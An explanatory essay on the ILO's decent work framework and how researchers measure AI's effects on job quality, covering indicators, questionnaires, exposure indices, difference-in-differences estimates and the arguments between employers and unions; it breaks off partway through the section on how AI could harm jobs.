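# The ILO decent work framework and the effects of AI on jobs

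## What the ILO means by decent work

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, uses the term "decent work" for productive work with a fair income, security, safety, equal treatment, rights and a voice for the worker. The ILO has built its programme around the idea since 1999, and since 2008 it has had a standard set of headings that a country can use to judge how far its jobs meet this description. Some researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) now use parts of that set. The framework lets researchers examine what happens to pay, hours, safety and other conditions in the jobs that remain, while public argument about AI and work mostly concerns how many jobs will disappear.

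### How the ILO reaches decisions

The states that signed the Treaty of Versailles founded the ILO in 1919, after the First World War. It began with 45 member countries and now has 187, according to EBSCO's *International Labour Organization (ILO)*. Employers and workers vote alongside governments, an arrangement the ILO calls tripartism.

The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* requires every member state to send four delegates to the International Labour Conference, which meets at least once a year. Two represent the government, one represents the country's employers and one represents its workers. Delegates vote as individuals, so a worker delegate can vote against their own government. Governments hold half the votes, and a Convention (an ILO treaty, binding on the states that ratify it) needs two-thirds, so governments cannot normally adopt one without some support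 from employers or workers.

Between Conferences, a Governing Body carries on the work. It has 56 full members: 28 from governments, 14 from employers and 14 from workers, according to doc.surf's *international labour organization*. It decides ILO policy, sets the Conference's agenda and elects the Director-General, who runs the permanent staff. *What is the ILO?*, from the international employers' federation (IOE), describes the same powers and notes that people often call the Conference an international parliament of labour.

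La Hovary (2015) argued in *A Challenging Ménage à Trois?* that a disagreement over how to interpret one Convention had revealed a changing balance of power between employers and workers, and that the ILO might need to rethink the basis of tripartism. Employers, unions and governments all helped write the ILO's texts on decent work, which is probably one reason why so much of the wording is broad.

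### The four pillars

Juan Somavia, a Chilean diplomat, became Director-General in 1999 and made "decent work" the theme of his first report to the Conference that June. He wanted a single aim for an organisation with many separate programmes, when cross-border trade and investment were changing labour markets quickly. According to Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on living and working conditions, the ILO reasoned that the level of employment cannot be separated from its quality. All societies have some notion of decent work, but quality can refer to the form of the work, its conditions, or the worker's feelings of value and satisfaction. The ILO also saw a need for social and economic systems that could guarantee basic security and still adapt to a highly competitive world market.

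The resulting agenda has four pillars: employment, rights at work, social protection and social dialogue. The Conference wrote them into a formal statement of the ILO's purpose, the *Declaration on Social Justice for Fair Globalization* (2008), which it adopted unanimously on 10 June that year. Wetland and Mahiga (2008) sent the full text to the United Nations on behalf of Norway and Tanzania. Their *Letter dated 21 October 2008 from the Permanent Representatives* described the declaration as the product of a wide consensus that globalisation needed a strong social dimension.

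The employment pillar, as the Conference defined it in 2008, covers skills and sustainable enterprises as well as jobs. Rights at work include freedom of association, collective bargaining, and an end to forced labour, child labour and discrimination. The Conference added a safe and healthy working environment to these rights in 2022. Social protection covers safe conditions, wages and hours as well as social security. Social dialogue is negotiation and consultation among governments, employers and workers' organisations.

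The Conference declared these objectives equally important and "inseparable, interrelated and mutually supportive", so that failure on one would harm progress on the others. It added that no country may treat the violation of basic rights as a legitimate way to compete. Under the declaration, therefore, a government cannot justify weaker rights by pointing to the extra jobs they bring. But the Conference left each member state to decide how to pursue the objectives based on its own conditions, and a declaration does not bind a state as a ratified Convention does.

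UN member states adopted the phrase in 2015, when they set the Sustainable Development Goals for 2030. Goal 8, as quoted in the UK government's *Promote sustained, inclusive and sustainable economic growth*, combines economic growth with full and productive employment and "decent work for all". One of its targets, reproduced in Yokohama National University's *Goal 8*, covers all women and men, including young people and people with disabilities. Progress on one part of the goal can hide a lack of progress on others. World unemployment was 4.9% in 2025, a historically low rate, according to SDG Action's *SDG 8*, yet one in five young people was not in work, education or training, and 138 million children were in child labour in 2024.

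In its *Centenary Declaration for the Future of Work*, the ILO (2019) committed itself to a "human-centred approach", in which economic, social and environmental policy should start from workers' rights and people's needs and aspirations. That principle is loose, but parts of the text are more definite. All workers should have adequate protection, with regard to their fundamental rights, an adequate minimum wage, maximum limits on working time, and safety and health. The delegates did not mention AI by name, but they asked states to use technological progress to achieve decent work, with a just sharing of the benefits, and to adopt policies on privacy, personal data and work through digital platforms. That September, the UN General Assembly took up the declaration in its own resolution, *International Labour Organization Centenary Declaration for the Future of Work* (2019), adopted without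 a vote.

Gilbert Houngbo, the current Director-General, has since applied the approach to AI in *A moment of choice* (2026), an ILO report to the Conference. He drew on it when he opened the 2026 session in Geneva, according to Digital Watch's *ILO chief calls for human-centred AI governance at labour conference*. Houngbo takes "human-centred" to mean that governments, employers and workers have to steer technological progress, because it will not necessarily advance decent work by itself.

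### The ten substantive elements

The four pillars are too general to check against an actual labour market. The 2008 Declaration therefore invited states to set up indicators, and that September the ILO brought together government, employer and worker experts to agree on a framework for them. The ILO's manual on the framework, *Decent Work Indicators* (2013), groups the indicators under ten "substantive elements". The table defines each element and gives one example of a decent work deficit, meaning a shortfall from the standard.

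| Substantive element | What it covers | Example of a deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Employment opportunities | Whether people who want work can find it, and find it in the formal economy | A 20-year-old with neither a job nor a place in education or training |
| Adequate earnings and productive work | Whether the work pays enough | An hourly wage below two-thirds of the median |
| Decent working time | Whether hours are neither too long nor too few | A working week of more than 48 hours |
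| Combining work, family and personal life | Whether the job leaves room for care and a private life | No maternity leave |
| Work that should be abolished | Work that no improvement in pay or hours could make acceptable | Forced labour |
| Stability and security of work | How firmly the worker holds the job | A contract that the employer can end without notice |
| Equal opportunity and treatment in employment | Whether sex, ethnicity, disability or migrant status affects access to jobs and pay | A woman who earns less than a man for work of equal value |
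| Safe work environment | Whether the work injures people or makes them ill | A fatal accident on a building site |
| Social security | Whether people have an income and health care when they cannot work | Old age without a pension |
| Social dialogue, employers' and workers' representation | Whether both sides can organise and bargain | A workforce with no right to form a union |

Some writers count eleven elements because the manual has another chapter on the economic and social context, with figures such as inflation and adult literacy. The ILO notes that these figures only help readers interpret the others and do not measure decent work itself.

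In its manual, the ILO links all ten elements to the rights at work pillar, eight to social protection, three to employment and only one to social dialogue. The small number for dialogue need not reflect a low priority, because dialogue is partly a means of securing the other elements. But a researcher who leaves out that one element omits the whole social dialogue pillar.

The manual is also a tool for describing national economies. Some of its indicators, such as public spending on social security as a share of national income, measure a country rather than a job, so nobody could observe them in an office where staff have begun to use AI. Others concern daily working life, and ILO training slides for statisticians phrase them as questions a worker might ask: what happens when I fall sick, how dangerous is the work, will I get paid leave when I have a baby?

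### The shorter list in studies of AI

Researchers who interview workers about AI have tended to use a list better suited to one person's job. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed 24 people in information technology (IT), restaurants and bars, and medicine about six aspects of what they call job decency: working hours, work-life balance, job security, growth opportunities, compensation and working conditions. They drew these from a psychological theory of working by Ryan Duffy and colleagues, a 2014 ILO report on employment trends, and a review of the research on decent work, rather than from the ILO manual.

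Most of the list still matches the ILO's elements well. Working hours correspond to decent working time, work-life balance to combining work, family and personal life, compensation to adequate earnings, and job security to stability and security of work. But the ILO's statisticians count people above a threshold, whereas Ghosh and colleagues asked people how they felt about their own situation. The doctors in their sample worked 50 to 75 hours a week, so all of them exceeded the ILO's limit of 48. The IT workers reported 39 or 40 hours, and two of the eight found their hours excessive even though they have no deficit by the ILO's measure.

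"Working conditions" corresponds more loosely to its nearest ILO element, a safe work environment. Some answers concerned strain and physical surroundings, but participants also talked about open-plan offices, flat hierarchies, free drinks and company outings, and several doctors complained of poor hospital equipment. A worker can be content on this item without having mentioned the risk of injury.

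Growth opportunities are the main addition. The ILO's framework has no element for learning or promotion, only an indicator for recent job training, which the ILO places under adequate earnings and productive work. The addition fits the ILO's later thinking, since the Conference gave lifelong learning a prominent place in the Centenary Declaration. It also seems sensible for research on AI, because AI may change the skills a job needs well before it changes the wage.

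The shorter list leaves out half of the ILO's elements. Omitting employment opportunities matters little in a study of people who already have jobs, and an interviewer would learn little about a software team by asking about child or forced labour. Omitting social security, equal treatment and representation is harder to justify. Ghosh and colleagues include social protection, equality and social dialogue in their own account of decent work, but not among the six aspects. Their interviews can therefore show how people see their hours and pay under AI, but not whether those people would have a pension, a fair chance of promotion or a union to represent them.

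Besides decency, they asked about meaningful work, which the ILO's elements mostly omit. Meaningful work is work that the worker finds significant and worthwhile, as distinct from work that meets minimum conditions. It includes autonomy, variety of skills, relations with colleagues, social image and recognition. An earlier case study, *The Impact of AI on Perceived Job Decency and Meaningfulness* (2024), also treated decency and meaningfulness as the two sources of job satisfaction. Ghosh and colleagues compare the pair to the psychologist Frederick Herzberg's 1959 distinction between "hygiene factors" such as salary and "motivators" such as recognition. Meaningfulness thus covers the feelings of value and satisfaction that the ILO had in mind in 1999.

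### Job quality and job quantity

In his 2026 report for the ILO, Houngbo distinguishes between technology's effects on job quantity and on job quality. Job quantity covers employment levels and the creation and displacement of jobs. Job quality covers the conditions under which people work: wages, working time, health and safety, opportunities for learning and career progression, and how much control workers have over their tasks, including autonomy and work intensity (the effort an hour of work demands). He observes that quantity gets more attention in public debate, largely because people fear unemployment. Job quality can change a good deal while employment stays level.

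Suppose an insurance company gives a hundred claims handlers a tool that drafts their letters, and keeps them all employed. If it raises each person's daily quota by half, their work may become more intense. If it leaves the quota alone and lets people finish earlier on the same pay, their jobs get better. Employment statistics would look the same in both cases because the number of jobs hasn't changed.

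Job losses can also make average job quality appear to improve. If the company used the tool to abolish its twenty worst-paid posts, average pay among the remaining staff would rise although nobody had received a raise. A survey of the remaining staff would show better jobs on average but leave out the people who had lost theirs. Job security is partly about the number of jobs and partly about their quality, since a worker who expects to be dismissed has a worse job today, even if the dismissal never comes.

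Decent work and job quality are therefore close but not the same. Unlike job quality, the ILO's framework covers whether people can find work at all, which is its first element. But Houngbo's definition of job quality includes autonomy and work intensity, which have no heading among the ILO's ten elements. Ghosh and colleagues place autonomy under meaningfulness. One study could therefore count a finding that AI has reduced workers' discretion as a loss of job quality, another could count it as a loss of meaning, and a study that kept strictly to the ILO's list could leave it out.

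### Two routes from AI to a job

Houngbo uses "AI" to mean systems that let machines perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, making predictions and generating content. These systems affect most jobs through either the tasks a worker performs or how an employer manages the worker.

Generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content on request, affects jobs mainly through their tasks. ChatGPT is the best-known example. All eight IT workers whom Ghosh and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 already used such tools in their everyday work. Houngbo's report for the ILO treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks, only some of which are usually affected by a new technology. Economists call it automation when AI takes over a task, and augmentation when AI assists a worker who keeps the job. Exposure is the degree to which AI could perform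 an occupation's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it that way, so high exposure does not determine whether a job will improve, worsen or disappear.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. It can affect workers who never use an AI tool themselves, such as a courier whose app picks the next delivery or a clerk whose employer scores performance by keystrokes. Not all such software involves AI, and some of it is quite simple, but Houngbo reports that employers increasingly use AI systems in recruitment, pay, scheduling and performance management. A single product can both assist and manage a worker, for example by drafting a call-centre agent's replies and reporting the agent's speed to a supervisor.

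AI is used in existing jobs, but it also creates new ones. Houngbo points to the often invisible people who label data for AI systems, among whom researchers have found significant decent work deficits.

The choice of list matters more for algorithmic management than for generative AI. When Ghosh and colleagues asked people to imagine an AI of their choosing at work, nearly all described a helper that took orders, wrote code or fetched patient records, and only one imagined a system that recorded attendance and working time. Questions about hours, pay and growth suit such helpers fairly well, but the elements that the shorter list omits also matter for software that manages people. A recruitment system can reproduce past discrimination, which is a matter of equal treatment. Representation matters when software sets pay or shifts because, as Houngbo notes, managers and workers have typically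 negotiated these.

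## How the dimensions are used to measure the effect of AI

To find out whether AI has made clerical work in a country better or worse, a researcher needs a measure of job quality, an idea of which jobs AI could have affected, and a comparison that separates AI's effects from those of other changes over the same period. The ILO's indicators measure job quality for whole countries, and psychologists have written questionnaires that measure it for individual workers. The other two require methods that have little to do with decent work.

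### National indicators

According to Castillo's *Decent Work Measurement Framework and Indicators*, twenty experts attended the 2008 meeting on the ILO's framework: five each for governments, employers and workers, and five independents. The version in the 2013 manual has 17 main statistical indicators, a longer set of additional ones for countries with the data, and some "future" ones that the ILO still had to develop. Another 21 indicators describe the law. Below are the definitions of four statistical indicators that bear on AI.

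| Indicator | Who counts | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive working time | People who actually worked more than 48 hours in the survey week, in all their jobs together | All employed people |
| Low pay rate | Employees whose hourly earnings in all jobs are below two-thirds of the median | All employees |
| Precarious employment rate | People on casual, seasonal or short-term contracts, or whose employer can end the contract at short notice or at will | All employed people |
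| Time-related underemployment | People who worked fewer hours than a national threshold and are willing and available to work more | All employed people |

The ILO took the 48-hour limit from its first Convention, adopted in 1919. Hours "actually worked" include slack periods, short rests and unpaid overtime, but not lunch breaks or commuting. If a clerk checks an AI tool's drafts at home in the evening, those hours should therefore appear in a household survey, though probably not in payroll records.

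All four indicators depend on a cut-off, so they miss changes that happen on one side of it. A worker who goes from 38 hours a week to 46 does not affect the first indicator, but one who goes from 48 to 49 adds a deficit. The ILO also recommends a table of hours in bands, in which the first worker would at least change rows. The cut-offs are also matters of judgement. *Measuring Decent Work with Statistical Indicators* (Anker, Chernyshev and colleagues, 2002), an early ILO attempt at a list of indicators, counted workers earning less than half the median wage, a much lower cut-off than two-thirds.

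The low pay line also moves with the median. If AI raised every wage by a tenth, the low pay rate would not change. If AI lowered wages in the middle but not at the bottom, the line would drop and the rate would fall, even though no low-paid worker earned more. The ILO advises users to read the rate alongside average real wages for this sort of reason. Average job tenure, an additional indicator of security, can mislead in a similar way. It tends to lengthen in a recession because employers lay off recent recruits first, and it would presumably also lengthen if AI led firms to stop hiring juniors.

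The legal indicators are descriptions. The one for maximum hours gives the legal limit, the rules on overtime pay, which workers the law excludes, roughly how many it covers on paper and in practice, and whether the country has ratified the Conventions on hours. Anker and Annycke (2009), in *Reporting regularly on decent work in the world*, advised the ILO to present this information in tables and not to convert it into scores.

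The manual's list of indicators has some gaps for a study of AI. It has no finished statistical indicator for combining work and family life. Its safety statistics cover injuries, time lost to them and the number of labour inspectors, so they would not include stress from constant monitoring. None of the 21 legal indicators concerns surveillance or decisions made by software.

National figures are also slow to change or noisy. Anker and Annycke point out that union density and the share of workers with a pension change only gradually, and that for some indicators the measurement error is large compared with a year's change. Other indicators vary sharply from year to year. For example, Finland lost 18 working days per thousand employees to strikes and lockouts in 2004 and 280 in 2005. Anker and Annycke suggest averaging such figures over three or five years. This is sensible for describing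 a country, but it would obscure the arrival of a technology that spreads in two years.

### Why the ILO publishes no overall index

The United Nations Development Programme publishes a Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income into one number that can be used to rank countries. ILO staff repeatedly proposed something similar for decent work. *Human Development and Decent Work* compares the two ideas, drawing partly on fifty interviews with UN officials and development experts. It reports that employers and some governments, especially in poorer countries, blocked the early attempts to measure decent work. The employers' federation objected in 2002 that decent work described an ideal with no upper limit. In 2008 the ILO said it did not intend to produce a composite index.

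It gave several reasons. A single number would ignore national circumstances, lose the detail in the separate indicators, and fail to convey the legal framework. Whoever built it would also have to decide how much each component counts, which conflicts with the principle that all parts of decent work are equally valuable.

Anker and Annycke, who worked on the question of a decent work index inside the ILO, thought an index would draw attention to decent work, much as the UN's index had drawn attention to human development. But choosing the components, weighting them and filling in missing national figures would require subjective judgement, and adding components would make the index harder for the public to understand. They recommended that the ILO publish a regular world report without an index.

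*Human Development and Decent Work* accepts the ILO's objections as valid but concludes that, without an index, decent work remains undefined and unmeasurable. That seems too strong, because the share of people who work more than 48 hours a week is a usable measurement even if it isn't combined with other indicators. But without an index, the ILO has no ready way to judge whether work has improved overall when one indicator improves and another gets worse, and studies of AI run into this problem.

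### Questionnaires for individual workers

A national indicator cannot show what happened to the people in one office. Ferraro, Pais and colleagues (2018) observed in *The Decent Work Questionnaire* that there were almost no measures of decent work for individual workers. Two questionnaires now fill much of that gap.

The Decent Work Scale, which Ryan Duffy and colleagues published in 2017, comes from the psychological theory of working that Ghosh and colleagues also drew on. Duffy's team started with a large pool of statements, gave them to 275 working adults, and used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements people tend to answer alike. Fifteen statements survived, in five subscales:

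- physically and interpersonally safe working conditions
- access to health care
- adequate compensation
- free time and rest
- organisational values that fit those of the worker's family and community

Ferraro and colleagues started from the ILO's substantive elements. They wrote 72 items and gave them to knowledge workers, 636 in Portugal and 1,039 in Brazil. The final Decent Work Questionnaire has 31 items and yields a global score as well as seven separate ones:

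- fundamental principles and values at work, such as fair treatment and freedom to express an opinion
- adequate working time and workload
- fulfilling and productive work
- meaningful remuneration for the exercise of citizenship, meaning pay that allows a dignified life
- social protection
- opportunities
- health and safety

The longer questionnaire suits a study of AI better. It covers workload, which the ILO's indicators omit, as well as prospects for advancement. The Decent Work Scale has no subscale for job security or career prospects. Its health care subscale would also be of little use for studying AI in a country where everyone has public health care, because a new tool at work would hardly affect the answers.

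Both instruments record workers' perceptions. This is useful for strain or fairness, where the worker's own view is much of what researchers want to know, but less so for pay, which payslips record more accurately. Answers also depend on expectations. An employee who has heard for a year that AI will give them more free time may rate their free time lower than before, even if it has not changed. A questionnaire given once describes jobs only at that moment. To measure the effect of AI, a researcher must give it before and after the tool is introduced, preferably also to people who did not get the tool.

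### Interviews and case studies

Interviews like those of Ghosh and colleagues can reveal what a fixed list of statements leaves out, such as how a tool changed the order of the day's tasks or why a worker distrusts it. In a workplace case study, the researcher also observes the work, reads company documents and asks managers for their views, and can often see whether the software or a reorganisation came first. Interviews with two dozen people or a study of a single firm cannot show how common an experience is, and a firm that admits researchers may treat its staff better than most.

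Surveys and interviews work well together. *Decent Work in the UK* combined a test of whether the Decent Work Scale is valid for British workers with a qualitative study of what decent work means to people there. In a study of AI, a survey might show that workload scores fell in one department, and interviews could then establish whether the AI tool caused the drop.

### The ILO's exposure index

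None of these methods identifies the jobs that AI could affect, so researchers usually use an exposure index for that. *Generative AI and jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) presents the ILO's current index, which replaced a 2023 version.

The team began with Poland's official classification of occupations, which divides jobs into nearly 30,000 tasks. They sampled 2,861 tasks and asked 1,640 workers in Poland how far generative AI could automate them. Harrington, in *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*, counts more than 50,000 human assessments in all. A smaller group of international experts also scored tasks, then discussed them in several Delphi rounds, in which experts see one another's answers and may revise their own.

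To extend the work from Poland to the rest of the world, the team put the agreed judgements into a repository and used it to develop an AI assistant, according to Aix-Marseille University's summary of the method. The assistant predicted a score for every task in the technical documentation of ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations. Scores run from 0, for a task that generative AI cannot automate, to 1, for a task that it can fully automate.

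Finally, the team sorted occupations by the average of their task scores and by how much those scores vary. The variation matters even when the averages are equal. For example, two hypothetical occupations with four tasks each could both average 0.55, one with scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 and the other with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. In the second, AI could do half of the tasks but little of the rest, so a person would probably still hold the job in a changed form. Exposed occupations fall into four gradients, from Gradient 1, where the average is low and the task scores differ a good deal, to Gradient 4, where nearly all tasks score high. Below these are two groups that Gmyrek, in *Occupational exposure to Generative AI*, labels "minimal exposure" and "not exposed".

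Combined with employment figures, the index implies that about a quarter of the world's workers are in an occupation with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in Gradient 4, the highest level. Clerical occupations rank highest, and some highly digital jobs have moved up since 2023. Women hold many of the clerical jobs, so 4.7% of employed women are in Gradient 4, compared with 2.4% of employed men. In high-income countries, 34% of workers have some exposure, compared with 11% in low-income countries. The gap between women and men is also wider in high-income countries, where 9.6% of employed women and 3.5% of employed men are in Gradient 4.

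These percentages measure only exposure, not how many employers have adopted AI or whether the exposed jobs have become better or worse. Janine Berg, who helped write the index, told a workshop that AI would transform more jobs than it made redundant, and that whether this was good or bad depended on how people managed the process. Her slides, *Generative AI and jobs* (Berg, 2025), also separate the automation of workers' tasks from the automation of managerial functions. The index covers only workers' tasks. A courier's tasks score low because generative AI cannot carry parcels, though software may determine the courier's route, pay and dismissal.

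### Differences in tasks and internet access

An index built this way gives an occupation the same score in every country, but the work itself can differ. Bookkeepers may spend the day in accounting software in one country, and keep paper ledgers and deal with customers at a counter in another. Internet access, which people need to use a chatbot, also varies between countries.

*Disruption without Dividend?*, a joint ILO and World Bank paper (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), combines exposure scores with household surveys from 135 countries, which cover around two-thirds of world employment. It also uses data on internet access and measures of the tasks that people actually do. Based on the mix of occupations alone, developing economies seem fairly well placed. A smaller share of their workers than in rich countries have jobs that AI could automate, and a similar share have jobs in which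 AI could assist them.

Unequal internet access makes the outlook worse for developing countries. Workers there whose jobs are open to automation are usually online already, so AI could displace them fairly soon, while workers whom AI could help often have no reliable connection. The ILO concluded in its announcement of the paper that disruption in these economies may come faster than productivity gains.

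The correction is large enough to reverse the reassuring reading of the earlier figures for poor countries. It is still an estimate of potential, not of actual changes in hours or pay.

### Attributing a change to AI

An exposure index does let a researcher form two groups, for instance clerks in Gradient 4 and workers whose occupations are not exposed, and follow a dimension of job quality in both. Economists call the method difference-in-differences. With invented figures for average weekly hours, it looks like this:

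| Group | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed workers | 40.0 | 40.6 | +0.6 |
| Other workers | 39.0 | 38.8 | −0.2 |

The estimated effect is the exposed group's change in weekly hours minus the comparison group's change, or 0.6 − (−0.2) = +0.8 hours (48 minutes) a week. The researcher assumes that without AI the exposed group's hours would also have fallen by 0.2, to 39.8, but they rose to 40.6. The exposed group worked longer hours to begin with, but this does not affect the estimate, which uses only the changes.

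The method depends on that assumption, which nobody can check directly. Researchers usually look at whether the two groups followed similar trends in the years before AI arrived. Even if they did, something else may have affected one group at the same time as AI. For example, exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, so a change in home working would affect them far more than building or cleaning jobs, and researchers using this method would attribute the difference to AI.

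Job losses can also distort average hours, just as they distort average pay, by changing who is in each group. For example, if employers use AI to replace part-time clerks, the average hours of the remaining clerks will be higher even if none of them works longer. Surveying the same individuals over time avoids this, but researchers then have to decide how to handle those who lose their jobs. The ILO's manual describes a related pattern in recessions, when layoffs can mean longer hours for the workers who stay.

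Not all workers exposed to AI use it. If only a quarter of the exposed group use AI and the rest are unaffected, an average effect of 0.8 extra hours across the group means an average of 3.2 extra hours per user (0.8 ÷ 0.25). A small average effect on an exposed occupation can therefore mean a large effect on the workers who use AI. This calculation doesn't work if AI also changes the jobs of colleagues who don't use it.

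The estimate is also subject to chance, because weekly hours vary a lot between people. If the standard deviation is 10 hours and the survey reaches a fresh sample of 1,000 people in each group each time, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.63 hours, so an effect of 0.8 hours could easily be luck. With 10,000 people in each sample, the standard error falls to 0.2 hours and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.2 hours. An effect of under an hour a week is hard to detect without a big survey, and harder still within one occupation.

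### When one dimension improves and another worsens

If the same comparison shows that pay in the exposed group has also risen relative to the others, the workers are earning more but working longer hours, and it is unclear whether AI has improved their jobs.

To combine earnings and working time into a single score, a researcher must first put both on a common scale. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better, the score for earnings rises by 4 points and the score for working time falls by 3. With equal weights, the overall score rises by half a point, because (4 − 3) ÷ 2 = 0.5. If working time counts twice as much as earnings, the overall score falls by about 0.7. The same two changes make the overall score fall whenever the weight on earnings is below three-sevenths, or about 43%.

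The scale also affects how much each dimension counts. Someone had to decide that working 48 more minutes a week lowers the score by 3 points rather than 1 or 6, and that decision affects the result as much as the formal weights do.

The ILO says that its objectives are equally important, but the result of weighting equally depends on whether the weights apply to indicators, elements or pillars. Weighting the 17 main indicators equally would give employment opportunities, which has four of them, nearly a quarter of the total, and working time, which has one, about 6%. Combining work and family life would get nothing, because it has no main indicator. Weighting the ten elements equally would give each a tenth, and weighting the four pillars equally would produce yet another result. Rival job quality frameworks use different dimensions.

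Anker and colleagues acknowledged in 2002 that the relative importance of each aspect of decent work varies from country to country and from person to person. A parent of small children may mind the extra 48 minutes more than a colleague with debts does. A researcher could ask workers for their own weights, but the answers would probably differ so much that an average would describe few of them, so it is safer to report each dimension separately. A study can reach an overall conclusion without weights only if no dimension improved while another worsened. Studies that cover few dimensions will meet this condition more often because they have fewer chances to find a conflict.

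### The age of the data

Much of the available evidence on AI and working conditions ends in 2023 or 2024, because national surveys take months to collect and process, and researchers then need time to analyse and publish them. In those years, most workers who used generative AI asked a chatbot a question and used the answer. By 2026, many employers use AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. Checking what an agent has done is a rather different job from asking a chatbot for a draft, so findings about workers who use chatbots may not apply to those who work with agents.

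The exposure scores also become outdated. Gmyrek and colleagues updated the ILO's index after only two years because the technology had improved and people understood it better. Their 2025 scores are based on what workers and experts believed generative AI could do at the time.

An outdated index can distort even a comparison based on fresh data. Suppose that by 2026 AI agents have lengthened the working week by 0.8 hours in occupations classified as exposed and by 0.5 hours in those classified as unexposed. The before-and-after comparison would subtract the second figure from the first, giving an effect of 0.3 hours. Researchers who keep the old groups would then find a smaller and smaller effect on working hours as AI spreads to more jobs.

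## The main views on whether AI improves or harms jobs

The data arrive late and are hard to interpret, so people who disagree about AI and job quality rely a good deal on arguments about how employers will behave. Employers' organisations and some economists expect AI to improve jobs. Trade unions and critical labour researchers expect employers to use it in ways that make jobs worse. Houngbo, the ILO's Director-General, thinks the outcome depends on laws, policies and bargaining. Others think the quality of jobs will matter less than whether enough paid work remains. Many people hold more than one of these views.

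### AI improves jobs

Nordic employers' confederations say in NHO's *Nordic Employers Joint Position Paper* that AI lets people move from repetitive activities to more strategic and creative ones. They add that AI can detect injuries at work and raise the alarm, and can relieve staff shortages, which harm employees' well-being. The point about shortages is probably their strongest, because they expect the EU's workforce to shrink by close to 2 million people a year. In a care home that cannot fill its vacancies, software that handles the paperwork could reduce everyone's workload without eliminating any jobs.

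Employers usually add that the benefits of AI depend on training. Tan (2026), in *Plenary Speech by SNEF President Mr Tan Hee Teck*, told the ILO's Conference on behalf of Singapore's employers that AI should free workers for "higher-value, more meaningful work", but that employers must invest in people as well as technology. Sako (2025), in *Making Artificial Intelligence (AI) Accessible, Inclusive and Beneficial for All*, similarly said at the United Nations, on behalf of the international employers' federation, that productivity gains will last only if people are ready for the new demands of work.

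Some of the employers' figures don't measure job quality. The Nordic confederations cite an estimate that AI could save the Danish public sector up to 12% of its salary spending. Workers gain only if the savings go to shorter hours, higher pay or more colleagues, and the employer could just as well save the money by employing fewer people. The confederations also point out that Sweden has lost 140,000 manufacturing jobs since 2000 and gained over 800,000 in services. Those figures are reassuring about the number of jobs, but they don't show whether the new jobs are as good as the old ones.

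Economists argue more specifically that less experienced and lower-skilled workers could gain most from AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) reports that in the first large field study of generative AI at work, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average, and by more for these workers. David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks AI could "extend the relevance, reach, and value of human expertise" (quoted in *Dream machine*, 2026). Older computers followed fixed rules, so they were best at replacing routine work. AI can also advise on decisions that require judgement, and a nurse or technician with good advice might take on tasks that once needed a more senior colleague.

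*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes two imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who have specialised training and median pay of $79,000 in the United States. One uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to give instructions so complete that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do the maintenance. The other takes a trained mechanic's photographs, diagnostic data and notes, suggests which tests to run, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases. An airline might buy either tool to cut costs and keep its planes flying, but the first would make the mechanic's training nearly worthless, while the second would make it more valuable.

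Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be better at assisting most experts than at replacing them, because a tool must be nearly flawless to replace someone but not to assist them. A stethoscope, for example, helps a doctor even though it cannot make a diagnosis. This argument relies on AI making mistakes, so it weakens as the systems improve. Acemoglu and colleagues say only that the core tasks of teachers, health workers and craft workers are ill-suited to full automation "at least at present".

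They are also stricter than most optimists about what helps workers. A new technology can make people better at their existing tasks, make machines better at theirs, move tasks from people to machines, let less expert people do expert tasks, or create new tasks for people. They consider only new tasks unambiguously good for workers. For example, computer networks and automated lighting gave electricians complicated cabling to plan and maintain. By this standard, the field study's most encouraging result is not unambiguously good, because experts may lose their pay premium when beginners catch up. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which automating an occupation's expert tasks opens it to more people but lowers its wages, while automating its simple tasks raises wages but opens it to fewer people.

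The economist Joshua Gans objected that schools also make scarce skills common, and nobody calls universal education bad for workers. He doubts that anyone can reliably predict which tools will help. An AI teaching aid might make good teachers more valuable, or it might lower their pay by letting many more people teach. Autor has since become more cautious about AI's effects on beginners. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, quotes him warning young professionals to beware of "the illusion of competence". He is presumably worried that people can produce expert-looking work with AI without learning to tell when it is wrong.

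Finally, optimists argue that higher productivity allows better wages and more leisure. The economist Alex Tabarrok, interviewed in Lichtenberg's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026), calculates that annual working hours in the United States fell from nearly 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 today, without a matching rise in unemployment. But the fall took a century and a half, and laws and unions helped to bring it about. The EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, notes that workers earn more at firms that have adopted AI, though those firms may have paid better to begin with.

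### AI harms jobs

Unions start by asking who controls the technology. Employers usually pay for a person's time, so when a tool saves an hour, they normally decide how to use it. Michael Manos, the chief technology officer of the business data company Dun & Bradstreet, told Lichtenberg that AI had cut eight hours of work to two and that he could now get 20 hours of work done. Competition gives other executives a reason to fill the saved time with more work, since a firm that sends its staff home early has higher costs per unit of output than a rival that raises its targets. Even a well-meaning employer might find it hard to give the time back to workers.

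Cheap monitoring could also weaken workers' bargaining position. Suppose a worker would gain the equivalent of £10 by slacking for a week, with a 5% chance that the manager notices and dismisses them. The threat of dismissal deters slacking only if the job is worth at least £200 more to the worker than the next best option, because 5% of £200 is £10. If software raises the chance of detection to 50%, the job needs to be worth only £20 more. The employer can then offer lower pay or a harder job and still get the same effort. Economists call pay set above the going rate to discourage slacking an efficiency wage. Unions rarely argue in these terms, but surveillance could reduce pay in this way even if nobody minded being watched.

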